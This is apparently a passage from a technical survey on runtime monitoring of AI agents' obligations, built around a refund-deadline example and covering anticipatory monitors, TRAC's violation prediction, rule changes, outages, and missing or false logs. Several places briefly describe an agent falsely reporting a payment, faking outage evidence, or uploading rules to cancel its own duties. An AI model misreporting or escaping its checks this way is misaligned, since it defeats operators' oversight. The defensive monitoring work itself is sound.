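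Checking that a refund payment equals the approved amount takes only a comparison. A ban on overpaying requires adding up payments in a running total, which puts it outside all four classes. A monitor may still finish on such a rule, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Rules also can't use "for every" or "there is some", so each refund would need its own copy of the rule, with constants such as R17, Ana and 80, whereas MFOTL covers all refunds with one formula.

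The researchers built a prototype called MonThe and ran 21 rules on five traces each. The ticket rule with t123 took 2.88 for all five traces, presumably seconds, though the results give no unit. Nineteen of the rules took less than 7. The two longest formulas took 121 and 158, and nearly all of that time went to preparing the automaton and conditions before monitoring began. The tests show that the method can run, but they don't measure how much warning it would give on a real agent's logs.

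Traces in this logic consist of numbered steps, so a rule can require a payment within three steps but not directly within 48 hours. An operator could add the time to each step as an ordinary number and require the payment's time to be at most 48. Because this is only a comparison, the rule stays in a class with a guaranteed answer. The monitor would still need clock ticks to report anything while the agent was idle. It would also wait until after hour 48 to report R17, because the rule doesn't account for the time a transfer takes.

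### What the shop knows about its bank

The missing fact can go into a separate model. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that take a timed automaton as a second input. The automaton represents an assumption about which runs the system could produce. The monitor's verdict of kept, violated or unsettled depends only on continuations that the automaton allows. A fourth verdict, "out of model", applies when the log matches no run in the model.

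The shop's model only has to specify that money arrives at least six hours after a transfer begins, without describing the language model.

| Hour | Full transfer to Ana | Verdict without the model | Verdict with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | not begun | unsettled | unsettled |
| 43 | not begun | unsettled | violated |
| 47 | under way since hour 44 | unsettled | violated |
| 49 | under way since hour 44 | violated | violated |

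For a single delay, the shop could add a rule that the transfer must begin by hour 42. A model is more useful when several delays interact, for example when a fraud check takes two hours and transfers leave only on working days.

A model of the system can also let a monitor confirm earlier that a rule will be kept. Cimatti and colleagues use the earlier rule that *a* must happen within 10 time units and *b* must not happen within 20. Without a model, no monitor can confirm before time 20 that this rule has been kept. Suppose the system never produces *b* in the first time unit or within 10 units after an *a*. If *a* then occurs at times 5 and 12, and there has been no *b*, the rule is certain to be kept at time 12. Similarly, if the bank guaranteed arrival within 24 hours, and a transfer of Ana's full refund began at hour 20, the monitor could confirm immediately that the refund obligation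 would be met.

These verdicts depend on the model being accurate. Suppose the bank introduces instant transfers and the shop forgets to update its model. Just after hour 42 the monitor reports a violation, and at hour 43 the agent sends Ana 80 euros, which arrive within a minute. No run in the model matches this log, so the verdict changes to "out of model". The definition doesn't allow it to ever change to "kept", even though Ana has her money almost five hours early. The shop has to discard the earlier verdict and check the rule again without the model.

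In that case, the shop at least discovers the mistake in the model. If a member of staff had cancelled the agent's task when the alarm went off, the instant transfer that exposed the mistake would never have happened.

An error in the other direction does less harm. If transfers really take at least ten hours, the miss is certain after hour 38, and the monitor's warning is correct but comes four hours later than it could have. The model should therefore contain the shortest time the bank could possibly take, not the usual time. Cimatti and colleagues suggest that assumptions can come from design documents or from data collected in operation. Operational data need more caution, because the fastest transfer so far may not be the fastest possible.

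### Building an automaton or rewriting the rule

An anticipatory monitor can do most of its computation before the run or during it. The usual approach builds a single automaton in advance that covers every possible log, so that each event then takes very little computation. The alternative uses formula progression, the rewriting method described earlier, and also checks after each event whether any continuation could still satisfy the remaining rule. For example, suppose a number *x* must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. If *x* is 0 and then 3, the remaining rule requires *x* to keep rising from 3 and also to reach 2. No continuation can do both, so the rule is permanently violated.

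Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, compared the two approaches and a combined monitor that starts by rewriting and switches to the automaton once it is ready. One set of tests used rules that a program had extracted from the event logs of real business processes, with traces from the same logs. Another took rules with arithmetic from earlier publications. Each test had a 180-second limit.

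| Measure | Automaton | Rewriting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-process tests finished, out of 3,637 | 2,621 | 3,535 | 3,577 |
| Median time for the finished tests | 0.01 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Arithmetic tests finished, out of 36 | 19 | 32 | not tested |

They also ran 4,471 tests with rules from a competition for automatic program construction. Over both large sets, rewriting finished 18 per cent more tests than the automaton method, and the combined monitor finished about 30 per cent more. On tests that both basic methods finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast as rewriting. Almost all its failures occurred in the construction stage, which took more than 90 per cent of its time. On tests with arithmetic, rewriting was faster whenever both methods finished.

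For refunds, a fifth of a second makes no difference, so the rewriting method has the advantage of finishing more often. However, in every test without arithmetic where it ran out of time and the automaton didn't, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this is because it is harder for their solver to prove that no suitable continuation exists than to find one. An anticipatory monitor is supposed to raise the alarm in those cases, which is a good reason to use the combined version.

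### Sampling a language model's next steps

Unlike these methods, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a system by Alamdari and colleagues, is meant to warn when an agent could still comply but probably won't. A labeller, which can be ordinary code or a language model, takes the record of what the agent has done and lists which facts are true at each step. Formula progression then updates the rules, and a predictor generates what the agent might do next.

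The first experiment tested whether this division of work detects violations that have already occurred. Several language models acted in three simulated settings: package delivery by truck, a text game about cooking and another about science experiments. Under one rule in the cooking game, an agent that takes the knife must chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps.

The baselines were language models that read the whole log and judged it against the rules in English. Some were given no examples, some were given examples of compliance and violation, and some were also given a correct list of the facts at each step. The score was F1, which is high only if a checker finds most of the real violations and reports few false ones. TRAC had the highest scores over 40 runs, and with a small language model as labeller it did better than the largest models as judges. The correct facts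 did not reliably help the judges, so their main difficulty was apparently the timing and order of events.

TRAC had some advantages in this test. The reference answers came from TRAC's own monitor with perfect labels, so only labelling mistakes could lower its score. The researchers also translated the cooking and science rules into logic by hand, and the test would not reveal a wrong translation. The models' labelling accuracy was 77 to 79 per cent in the truck setting, 87 to 99 per cent for cooking and 98 or 99 per cent for science.

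A second experiment used artificial logs to isolate the problem with timing. The models had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed it, with 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail when the gap reached about 10 steps, and their accuracy dropped almost to chance. The strongest models handled this rule, but they too became less accurate when a rule allowed 16 different sequences of events. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may handle longer gaps.

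For prediction, TRAC asks the agent's own model to continue the run several times, checks each continuation against the rules, and calculates:

> estimated risk = continuations that contain a violation ÷ all sampled continuations

In the experiment, each continuation covered the next three steps. When the risk of breaking a rule exceeded a threshold, TRAC intervened by choosing among five possible outputs, reminding the agent of the remaining requirement, or taking the next action from a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. The baseline was the same agent without intervention, and it also had the rules in its prompt at every step.

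Across 40 runs in each setting, every combination of model and setting had less frequent violations with at least one kind of intervention, and the agents' task performance did not fall significantly. Alamdari and colleagues chose agents that were good enough to follow instructions but still broke rules fairly often, so the benefit may be smaller for an agent that rarely breaks rules.

The result is encouraging, but it measures prediction and intervention together, so it doesn't show how many of the warnings were right. There was also no comparison with an agent that received the same reminders at random or at every step, so some of the improvement may not be due to the predictions.

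Ana's refund would be a harder case. Three steps might take an agent a few seconds, while her deadline is two days away. The sampled continuations also contain no new outside input, such as a bank rejecting a transfer. If the agent has stopped working on the refund, there may be no next step to sample until something triggers it again. A predictor for refunds would need to simulate the passage of time and the agent's schedule as well as its next few outputs.

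### How early to warn

A verdict that is certain comes too late to prevent the miss. After hour 42, all the shop can do about R17 is limit the damage. To get Ana her money on time, someone has to act while the verdict is still unsettled, when any warning may turn out to be unnecessary.

The simplest early warning is a countdown. Grosen and colleagues' monitor gives a lower bound on the time until a rule could be violated, and the same idea works with the six-hour model. If no full transfer is under way at hour 38, the agent has four hours left to begin one. The shop could ask for an alarm whenever less than four hours remain to begin a transfer. This doesn't require guessing how the agent will behave, but an agent that always sends transfers at the last moment would set off an alarm for every refund.

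A predictor could avoid warning about refunds that the agent will probably handle in time, but when misses are rare, most of its warnings can still be false. Suppose the shop approves 1,000 refunds a day and the agent would miss the deadline on 10 of them. A predictor that detects 9 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest produces about 59 warnings, of which about 50 are false. That may be acceptable if a warning only leads someone to look at the refund, but it would be a poor basis for taking refunds away from the agent.

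The warning threshold should therefore depend on the cost of a check and the cost of a missed deadline. If a check costs 2 euros, a late refund costs the shop 40 euros, and a check always prevents the miss, warnings are worthwhile when the risk is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5 per cent. Estimating such small risks takes many samples. If a refund's true risk is 10 per cent, there is about a 12 per cent chance that none of 20 sampled continuations will show a violation. With 100 continuations that chance is negligible, but the shop pays for five times as many model calls for every open refund each time it estimates the risk.

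The monitor should record the estimated risk separately from the verdict, however high the estimate is. If the predicted risk for R17 is 95 per cent at hour 40 and the agent begins a full transfer at hour 41 that arrives at hour 47, the agent has met its obligation, and a log that had already listed the refund as violated would be wrong.

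## When participants, objects or rules change during operation

In an open environment, the operator doesn't know all the participants, objects or rules when building the monitor. A shop, for example, gains customers and may add a second refund agent. Every approval introduces a new refund number, and management may occasionally change the 48-hour limit. New customers and refunds cause little trouble, because a rule with variables already covers them. A new limit is harder to handle, because some refunds will be pending when it takes effect.

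### New customers, refunds and agents

Suppose a customer, Cem, opens an account at hour 31, and an hour later a supervisor approves refund R21 of 45 euros for him. MonPoly adds the row (R21, Cem, 45) to its table of approvals and checks it like any other, so nobody has to rebuild the monitor.

Frameworks for norms can work in the same way. *Custard* (Chopra and Singh, 2016) turns the general form of a norm into database queries that find its instances and the stage each has reached. Fornara and colleagues made this generality a design goal. They object that in ODRL, a standard language for usage policies, whoever writes a policy must name its debtor.

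They also distinguish duties that fall on one person from those that fall on a whole group. When a car enters Milan, only its owner has to pay. When a school bell rings, all students have five minutes to reach their classrooms. The school rule covers a student who joined yesterday. But a student who never arrives leaves no event in the log, so the monitor needs a list of students to detect the absence. If every agent in the shop must confirm a new policy within a day, the monitor needs a register of agents that records when each one joined and left.

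When an agent is replaced, its duties need a new holder. If the shop switches to a newer model at hour 30, and the log identifies agents by version, the duty to pay Ana stays with a program that no longer runs. It is safer to assign the duty to a role, "refund agent", and to log which program holds that role.

### New tools and duplicate identities

A variable can stand for a new customer, but not for a new kind of event. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for instant transfers, which the log records as *instant_paid*. If the agent uses it to send Ana 80 euros at hour 30, the monitor still requires paid(R17, Ana, 80) and reports a missed deadline after hour 48. Someone will probably investigate that false alarm, but with a prohibition, the same gap produces no alarm. A rule against overpaying that adds up *paid* events would not count instant transfers, however large.

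Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, call a monitor imperfect for a norm if it can't observe enough to tell whether the norm has been violated. A new tool can make a monitor imperfect even if the monitor and the norm stay the same.

One remedy is to declare how the new action relates to old ones. Fornara and colleagues use OWL to declare, for example, that playing an audio file implies using it, so a ban on use also covers playing. If the shop declares that an instant transfer is a kind of payment, the refund rule can stay as it is. Someone has to make these declarations, so the monitor should flag any unclassified event type. Preferably, the shop should classify a tool before the agent can use it.

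Duplicate identities cause similar errors. Suppose Ana has a customer account and a guest record under her email address. If the approval refers to one and the payment to the other, the monitor reports a missed refund even though she received it. A limit of 200 euros in refunds per customer would allow her 400, 200 under each record. A table of matching records solves this for known duplicates, but a wrong match would make the monitor treat two people as one.

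### Monitoring when nobody owns the system

Agents may also change identity on purpose. A shop controls its agents' accounts, but on a platform where agents have different owners, an agent that breaks a rule can leave and return under another name. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that fines may then be impossible to collect, so they can't pay for monitoring. A central monitor may also cost too much. They propose that agents check one another in return for tokens, which have value only because agents need them to use the platform.

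In one example, agents post content on the web and must not post anything abusive or that breaches copyright. Posting costs one token. Agents whose token balance is below a threshold volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one at random. If the checker finds a violation, the system discards the post and gives the checker 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the proportion of posts that break the rules. If 5 per cent do, the reward is 20 tokens, and a checker finds a violation in one of every 20 checks on average. Each check therefore earns about one token, the price of a post.

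Tokens only pass from one agent to another, so the total stays constant. If too many were in circulation, no agent would need to check posts, and if there were too few, agents often wouldn't have enough to post.

If violations are accidental, this arrangement can catch all of them. Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently patient agents, there is an equilibrium in which every post gets checked and no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything, so the tokens make full monitoring stable but don't guarantee that agents will reach it.

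If agents benefit from breaking the rule, no equilibrium has perfect enforcement:

1. Suppose checkers catch every violation. Agents then gain nothing from bad posts and stop submitting them.
2. Checkers are paid only for finding violations. With none to find, they save effort by claiming to have checked.
3. Without real checks, agents can profit from bad posts again.

The designer can still make violations as rare as desired by having the system wait until an agent submits a post, then decide at random whether to check it. If a good post is worth 1 to the agent and an undetected bad one is worth κ, the system should check with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad post then has an expected value of (1/κ) × κ = 1, the same as a good one. For κ = 4, the system checks three posts in four. The reward depends on the violation rate the designer will tolerate, so a target of one in a thousand requires a reward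 of 1,000 tokens. In simulations with as few as 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens soon stabilized.

The scheme assumes that a checker can recognise a violation objectively. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues extend the approach in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* to communities such as Wikipedia, where people may reasonably disagree about borderline cases.

The 2016 scheme also covers only prohibitions. It doesn't transfer easily to deadlines because volunteers check submissions, such as posts, and an unpaid refund doesn't produce one. The creditor usually has the best reason to monitor a debt. Ana can easily see whether she has her money, and she doesn't need tokens as an incentive to check. Relying on the creditor fails if they don't know about the duty, as when a hospital patient doesn't know that a doctor should have signed a report.

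### Cutting the limit while Ana's refund is pending

At hour 30, the shop cuts its time limit for refunds from 48 hours to 24. Ben has received his refund, but Ana's has been pending for 30 hours.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) classifies a revision as a relaxation if the new rule allows more behaviour than the old one, and as a strengthening if it allows less. The 24-hour rule is a strengthening, since every run that keeps it also keeps the 48-hour rule. But this comparison doesn't give a deadline for R17, which began under one rule and will end under the other. At least four answers are possible, and the last column below shows how each would affect another refund, approved at hour 29.

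| Answer | Deadline for R17 | Verdict on R17 | Deadline if approved at hour 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old deadline stands | hour 48 | missed at hour 48 | hour 77 |
| The new limit runs from approval | hour 24 | missed as soon as the rule changes | hour 53 |
| The new limit runs from the change | hour 54 | met at hour 50 | hour 54 |
| The change cancels the duty | none | cancelled | none |

**The old deadline stands.** The agent may have relied on the old rule, for example by scheduling Ana's payment for hour 45 and dealing with more urgent refunds first. Law usually takes this approach, since enacting or repealing a rule normally has no retroactive effect (Maranhão et al., 2023). The disadvantage is that some customers approved earlier have to wait longer. A refund approved at hour 29 isn't due until hour 77, while one approved at hour 31 is due at hour 55.

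**The new limit runs from approval.** This treats all customers alike. If the shop has decided that 24 hours is long enough to wait, Ana has already waited too long. This reading helps the shop find customers who need attention, but it is unfair as a verdict on the agent, because the 24-hour limit was not yet in force when Ana's 24 hours ran out. It could also reverse verdicts that were supposed to be final. A refund paid 26 hours after approval, which met the old rule, would become a miss.

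**The new limit runs from the change.** The agent gets a full 24 hours' notice, and the new limit applies to everyone immediately. But for R17, the stricter rule makes the deadline six hours later, so Ana's late payment at hour 50 becomes punctual. The deadline also becomes later for any other refund that has been pending for more than 24 hours when the rule changes.

**The change cancels the duty.** This makes sense if the reason for the duty has gone, for instance when human staff are taking over all open refunds. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which ends a rule for the future, from annulment, which treats it as if it had never applied. *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective* (Gómez-Sebastià, Álvarez Napagao and colleagues, 2012) includes both among the changes a monitor should support, along with prospective and retroactive enactment. Cancellation is the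 worst choice if the agent is still responsible for paying Ana, because the agent would no longer have any deadline. The shop could also cancel awkward obligations by reissuing its rule with a trivial change.

The shop would do better to use the earlier of the old deadline and 24 hours after the change. R17 is then still due at hour 48, and the refund approved at hour 29 is due at hour 54. No customer waits longer because of the stricter rule, and the agent always has at least 24 hours' notice of an earlier deadline.

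MFOTL can express this if the log records the rule change as an event, *changed*. Refunds approved before the change keep their 48 hours, and later ones get 24. The agent must also pay every refund still open at the change within 24 hours of it:

> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ¬◆changed → ◇[0,48] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)
>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ◆changed → ◇[0,24] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)
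>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. changed ∧ (¬paid(*r*, *c*, *a*) S approved(*r*, *c*, *a*)) → ◇[0,24] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)

If nobody decides how a rule change affects existing deadlines, the way someone updates the software will determine it. A monitor that stored Ana's deadline as hour 48 when the supervisor approved her refund will keep that deadline. If someone replaces 48 with 24 in the formula and reruns the whole log, the new limit runs from approval. A new monitor that starts at hour 30 with empty tables will have no record of R17. Researchers are still working on how to reconfigure running monitors. The Runtime Verification 2026 *Program* (2026) lists a paper by Kristensen, Wright and colleagues on doing so with "context transfers".

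The monitor should also record which version of the rule it used for each verdict. Otherwise, the shop could extend the limit to 72 hours at hour 49, rerun the log and make Ana's missed deadline disappear.

### SLEEC@run.time

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that controls robots with rules people can change while the robot is running. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a default duty and, where needed, exceptions. The system goes beyond monitoring by making the robot carry out the duties the system identifies.

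The rules take the form of an abstract state machine, a model whose state consists of data values and whose if-then rules update them at each step. A simulator called ASMETA runs the model directly, so the version that analysts check for conflicts is also the version that controls the robot. The whole system works as a loop:

1. **Monitor:** A component reads the robot's sensors and converts the readings into conditions. For example, 26 degrees or more becomes "the room is too warm".
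2. **Analyse:** When a condition changes, the simulator runs one step of the model to find out which rules apply.
3. **Plan:** The model outputs the resulting obligations, with any delay, time limit or fallback.
4. **Execute:** Another component converts the obligations into tasks, and the robot's own software performs them ahead of anything it had already planned.

To add, remove or revise a rule, someone uploads a new version of the model to the simulator. The other components keep running.

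The main case is a robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and follow a diet at a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules requires it to wake a sleeping patient gently at mealtime within five minutes, and otherwise to alert a nurse. The model outputs the time limit and the fallback with the duty, but another component has to count the minutes. The prototype on ARI, a humanoid robot, doesn't count them yet, so De Sanctis and colleagues have not shown a deadline and its fallback working on that robot. They demonstrated ARI with a single rule about exercise sessions.

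For the measurements, they simulated the patients' conditions on a small wheeled robot and ran the rules on a separate computer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 750 random combinations of conditions | correct obligations in all 750 |
| Time from a change in conditions to the robot receiving its obligation | 76.1 milliseconds on average, 104 at most |
| Part of that time spent running the model | 1.68 milliseconds on average |
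| 110 artificial sets of 10 to 60 rules, with 50 cases each | the simulator's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses |

A clause here is a default duty or an exception. Running time grows quadratically with the number of clauses, so twice as many take about four times as long, but realistic sets are small. The simulator took 15 milliseconds for a model about the size of the largest published set considered, with 39 rules.

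The perfect score shows that the system applied its rules as written, not that the rules are right for patients, because the expected answers followed the same interpretation of the rules. In the formal model, an exception counts only if all the exceptions listed before it hold. The mealtime rule lists sleep, then deep REM sleep, then a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which requires a nurse. If a patient is awake, not ready to eat and at risk of hypoglycaemia, the first exception doesn't hold, so the robot only reminds the patient to eat. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in the exercise rule and say the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems. They interviewed four experts, whose suggestions improved the rules, but all four were researchers in computing-related fields.

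De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, apply the design to a firefighting drone but do not report a systematic evaluation. The drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead. If a person is nearby and the temperature is above 35 degrees, which suggests a fire, neither duty applies. GSSI Robotics' *Firefighter Scenario* includes the code and one logged run. In that run, a person is nearby, the temperature is 10 degrees, and the model correctly outputs "go home" after about 40 milliseconds.

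Two of the drone's rules have conflicting time limits. One forbids the drone to go home within five minutes of the alarm, while the other requires it to go home within one minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. The programmers noted the conflict and disabled the five-minute rule. Their code for that rule is also wrong because it requires the drone to go home after five minutes, while the written rule only forbids it to go earlier.

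The drone's code clears every obligation at the start of each step, then works out new ones from current conditions. This suits a duty that depends on a lasting condition, such as a person standing nearby. But if the shop ran its refund rule this way, Ana's approval at hour 0 would create an obligation that the model would delete at its next step. The 48-hour deadline would survive only if another component had stored it. Uploading a new limit at hour 30 therefore wouldn't determine which deadline applies to R17. None of the measurements involved changing a rule while a duty was pending.

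Some rules should be harder to change than others. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self Adaptive Systems* (2026) criticises rules fixed at design time because people's ethical preferences differ and change, but it still requires systems to stay within legal and safety limits. For example, a shop may change its own refund deadline but not a deadline set by the GDPR. The shop also has to control who can upload rules, since an agent that can upload them could cancel its own obligations.

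### Outages and the agent's share of the blame

Suppose the payment service fails at hour 40 and works again at hour 49. If Ana's refund was still open at hour 40, the agent will miss the deadline whatever it does next. The shop can allow for this by splitting its rule into an assumption about what the environment must supply, here a working payment service, and a guarantee of what the agent must do if the environment supplies it.

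How much the shop assumes determines how much it excuses. It might assume that the service never fails, that it works throughout the 48 hours after each approval, or only that it works for one unbroken hour in that time. Let *up* be true at every log entry while the service is working, with a status check every minute. The last two versions are then:

> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ □[0,48] up → ◇[0,48] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)
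>
> □ ∀*r*, *c*, *a*. approved(*r*, *c*, *a*) ∧ ◇[0,47] □[0,1] up → ◇[0,48] paid(*r*, *c*, *a*)

If the agent misses R17, the verdict on the agent depends on the outage and the assumption:

| Outage | Assumes no failure ever | Assumes 48 working hours | Assumes one working hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| one minute, a week earlier | excused | breach | breach |
| hours 3 to 4 | excused | excused | breach |
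| hours 40 to 49 | excused | excused | breach |
| hours 0 to 49 | excused | excused | excused |

If the rule assumes that the service never fails, it is useless, because one brief outage excuses every missed refund in the log. Assuming that the service works throughout the 48 hours is also too generous, because an hour's outage on the first morning would excuse a failure to pay two days later, which it hardly explains.

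When an assumption fails, the formula counts as satisfied whether or not the agent pays. A monitor that reported only "kept" would put Ana's unpaid refund in the same category as Ben's. The monitor should report "assumption failed" as a separate result and keep the debt to Ana open. If the payment company has promised the shop a working service, the shop can monitor that promise as the company's obligation, and the log will show which party failed.

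An outage that the agent could have foreseen is harder to handle. Suppose that at hour 20 the payment company notifies the agent of maintenance from hour 40 to hour 49. The agent leaves Ana's refund until hour 45, and the payment fails. If the checker assumes that the service will work for all 48 hours, it excuses the agent, even though the agent had 20 hours after the notice in which to pay. If the checker assumes only one working hour, it correctly reports a breach. But it would also blame the agent if the service had failed without warning, which seems unfair because the 48-hour limit allowed the agent to wait.

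The excuse should therefore depend on the warning as well as the outage. For example:

> An outage that lasts beyond the deadline excuses a missed refund, unless the agent had at least four hours of working service after receiving both the approval and a notice of the outage.

R17 is a breach if the notice came at hour 20, but the agent has an excuse if the notice came at hour 38 or never came. The rule includes the approval because notice doesn't help if the supervisor approves a refund ten minutes before a three-day outage. Four hours is a judgement about how quickly the agent should react, and another shop might choose a different figure.

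The notice should affect only whether a missed deadline has an excuse. If it also moved Ana's deadline up to hour 40, and the maintenance then finished early and the agent paid her at hour 46, the monitor would report a miss even though she was paid within the original 48 hours.

A monitor can check whether the notice reached the agent, for example as a message or a tool result. If the company only posted it on a status page that the agent never opened, the question is whether the agent should have looked. The shop can settle this in advance by requiring the agent to check the page every morning, which is an ordinary obligation with a deadline. Some outages are foreseeable without notice, such as those of a service that fails every Sunday night, but the monitor can account for them only if someone has written the pattern into the rule.

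Evidence of an outage should come from an independent program that tests the payment service from another account. If the agent supplied the evidence, it could excuse a missed refund by reporting a false outage. A rejected payment is not enough evidence, because the service may have blocked the agent's account for sending too many requests. In that case, the program would show that the service was still working, and the missed refund would count as the agent's breach.

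## When records are missing, late or false

So far, the monitor's log has contained every relevant event, in the right order and with the right details. In practice, entries go missing or arrive late, clocks drift, and an agent may report a payment it never made. The table below shows how five such faults could affect the refund case. The first two apply to the original events, and the other three need small changes to them.

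| Fault | Verdict if the monitor takes the log at face value | Verdict that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The log loses everything from hour 40 to hour 49, including Ana's 60 euros | R17 missed | R17 unknown |
| Ben's approval reaches the monitor after his payment | R18 missed at hour 58 | R18 met |
| Ana's 80 euros have the timestamp 47:58, from a clock that may be five minutes wrong | R17 met | R17 unknown |
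| One log records 60 euros to Ana at hour 47, and another records 80 | depends on the log | R17 unknown |
| The agent reports paying Ana 80 euros at hour 46, but the bank has no such payment | R17 met | R17 missed, if the bank's records are complete |

In the first row, "missed" happens to be correct. But the log would look the same if the agent had paid Ana in full at hour 45 and then paid her again by mistake at hour 50. The second row shows the result if the event-calculus rules process events in order of arrival, which makes Ben's payment seem to come before the approval.

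### Filling gaps as messages arrive

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor that accepts messages in any order and allows for lost ones. Its logic extends MTL so that a rule can store a value from one event, such as a customer number, and compare it with values in later events. One of the paper's test rules, which requires a bank to report every transaction above $2,000 within three time units, has the same form as the refund rule.

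Every statement in this logic is true, false or unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other is unknown, and false only if both are false. "A and B" is false if either part is false, and true only if both are true. In all other cases, the combination is unknown.

The obligation "the agent pays within 48 hours" is met if the agent pays at any moment in that window. One record of the right payment is enough to satisfy it, even if other records are missing. To find a violation, the monitor has to rule out a payment at every moment, so a single gap in the records can keep the verdict unknown.

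The monitor represents what it knows as a timeline, which starts as one blank stretch from time zero onwards. It then updates the timeline in three ways:

1. When a message arrives, the monitor splits the blank stretch around the message's timestamp, which leaves a single point with a blank on either side.
2. It fills in the event's data at that point.
3. When it learns that a blank stretch contains no events, it deletes the stretch.

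The third step needs evidence that nothing happened, which the senders can provide by numbering their messages. Suppose one program sends all five refund events, numbered 1 to 5, and the outage delays number 4.

| Message received | Stretches that may still contain events | R17 | R18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ana's approval, hour 0 | after hour 0 | unknown | no approval yet |
| 2: Ben's approval, hour 10 | after hour 10 | unknown | unknown |
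| 3: Ben's 80 euros, hour 20 | after hour 20 | unknown | kept |
| 5: Ana's 80 euros, hour 50 | hours 20 to 50, and after hour 50 | unknown | kept |
| 4: Ana's 60 euros, hour 47 | after hour 50 | violated | kept |

When message 5 arrives, the message numbers show that one event is missing between hours 20 and 50. That event could be Ana's full payment until message 4 arrives and rules this out. If message 4 never arrives, R17 stays unknown, however long the monitor runs.

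If several programs send events, the monitor can delete a stretch only when no program can still send an event that belongs to it. A program with nothing to report for a week could therefore delay the verdict on R17 by a week. Regular numbered status messages from every sender would prevent this.

Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never changes a verdict the monitor has already reported. They also prove that the monitor reports a verdict exactly when the messages received so far determine one under the three-valued rules. These verdicts match what happened as long as no sender sends false messages.

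Like the simpler monitors described earlier, this one can fail to reach a verdict that a person would reach. It treats "The agent paid R17 in time or it didn't" as unknown while both halves are unknown, even though the whole statement must be true.

In a speed test, the prototype checked the bank-reporting rule on one minute of artificial events, at about 100 events per second. It took around 1 second when the events were in order and 3.5 seconds when random delays (standard deviation 10 seconds) had shuffled them. The prototype and MonPoly would both be fast enough for the shop. MonPoly was up to a thousand times faster on the rules that both tools accept, but it needs its events in order.

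### Uncertain times and conflicting logs

A clock error turns the time of a payment into a range. If an entry has the timestamp *t* and the clock may be wrong by up to *e* in either direction, the payment took place between *t* − *e* and *t* + *e*. For a deadline *d*:

- the payment was on time if *t* + *e* ≤ *d*
- it was late if *t* − *e* > *d*
- otherwise, the verdict is unknown

If a timestamp can be off by up to five minutes, a payment stamped 47:58 was made between 47:53 and 48:03, so it could be on time or late.

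The approval's timestamp can also be wrong. If it came from a second clock that can be off by as much as the first, the deadline itself may be five minutes out, and only payments stamped 47:50 or earlier are certain to be on time. If one clock stamped both events and its error didn't change in between, the errors cancel out and the payment stamped 47:58 was on time. It therefore helps to take both timestamps from the same clock, even if that clock is slightly wrong.

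The monitor can use the same three values when two logs disagree. It treats each detail on which they differ as unknown, so the disagreement matters only if it could change the verdict. If one log records a payment of 60 euros to Ana at hour 47 and the other records 65, that payment didn't give her the full 80 euros either way. If the second log records 80, the monitor can't settle R17 until someone finds out which log is right.

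Checking each log separately and accepting any verdict on which they agree can give a wrong answer. Suppose the shop requires both a payment and a receipt within 48 hours, and one log contains only the payment while the other contains only the receipt. Each log on its own shows a violation, but the agent may have done both things, with one entry missing from each log.

Matching logs can also mislead. If the accounting system copies its entries from the payment tool, identical entries in the two systems are only one piece of evidence.

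Basin, Klaedtke and other colleagues have worked on separate methods for imprecise timestamps and for logs that are incomplete and disagree with each other. The method for logs can run alongside the system, but Basin and colleagues note that it doesn't address how to issue new verdicts as gaps in the logs are filled.

### Events that the monitor can't tell apart

Most monitors treat a fact missing from an entry as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this leads to errors for a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor sometimes can't tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one type of radiation from another.

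In their example, the first barrel has a cut and emits gamma radiation, but the monitor receives neither fact. A standard monitor then reports that the rover has inspected an undamaged barrel and moved on to the next, as one rule requires. When the rover aborts its mission at the second barrel because of gamma radiation, the monitor reports that it broke another rule, which forbids aborting without such radiation. Both verdicts are wrong, although they are supposed to be final.

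Ferrando and Malvone change the monitor in four steps:

1. Replace each fact with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false".
2. Group the facts that the monitor can't tell apart. A group is true if every fact in it is true and false if every fact in it is false. Otherwise, the monitor has no information about it.
3. Build three automata from the rule, one for logs that could still lead to "satisfied", one for "violated" and one for "undefined", which means that the monitor can never find out.
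4. After each event, report which of these outcomes are still possible.

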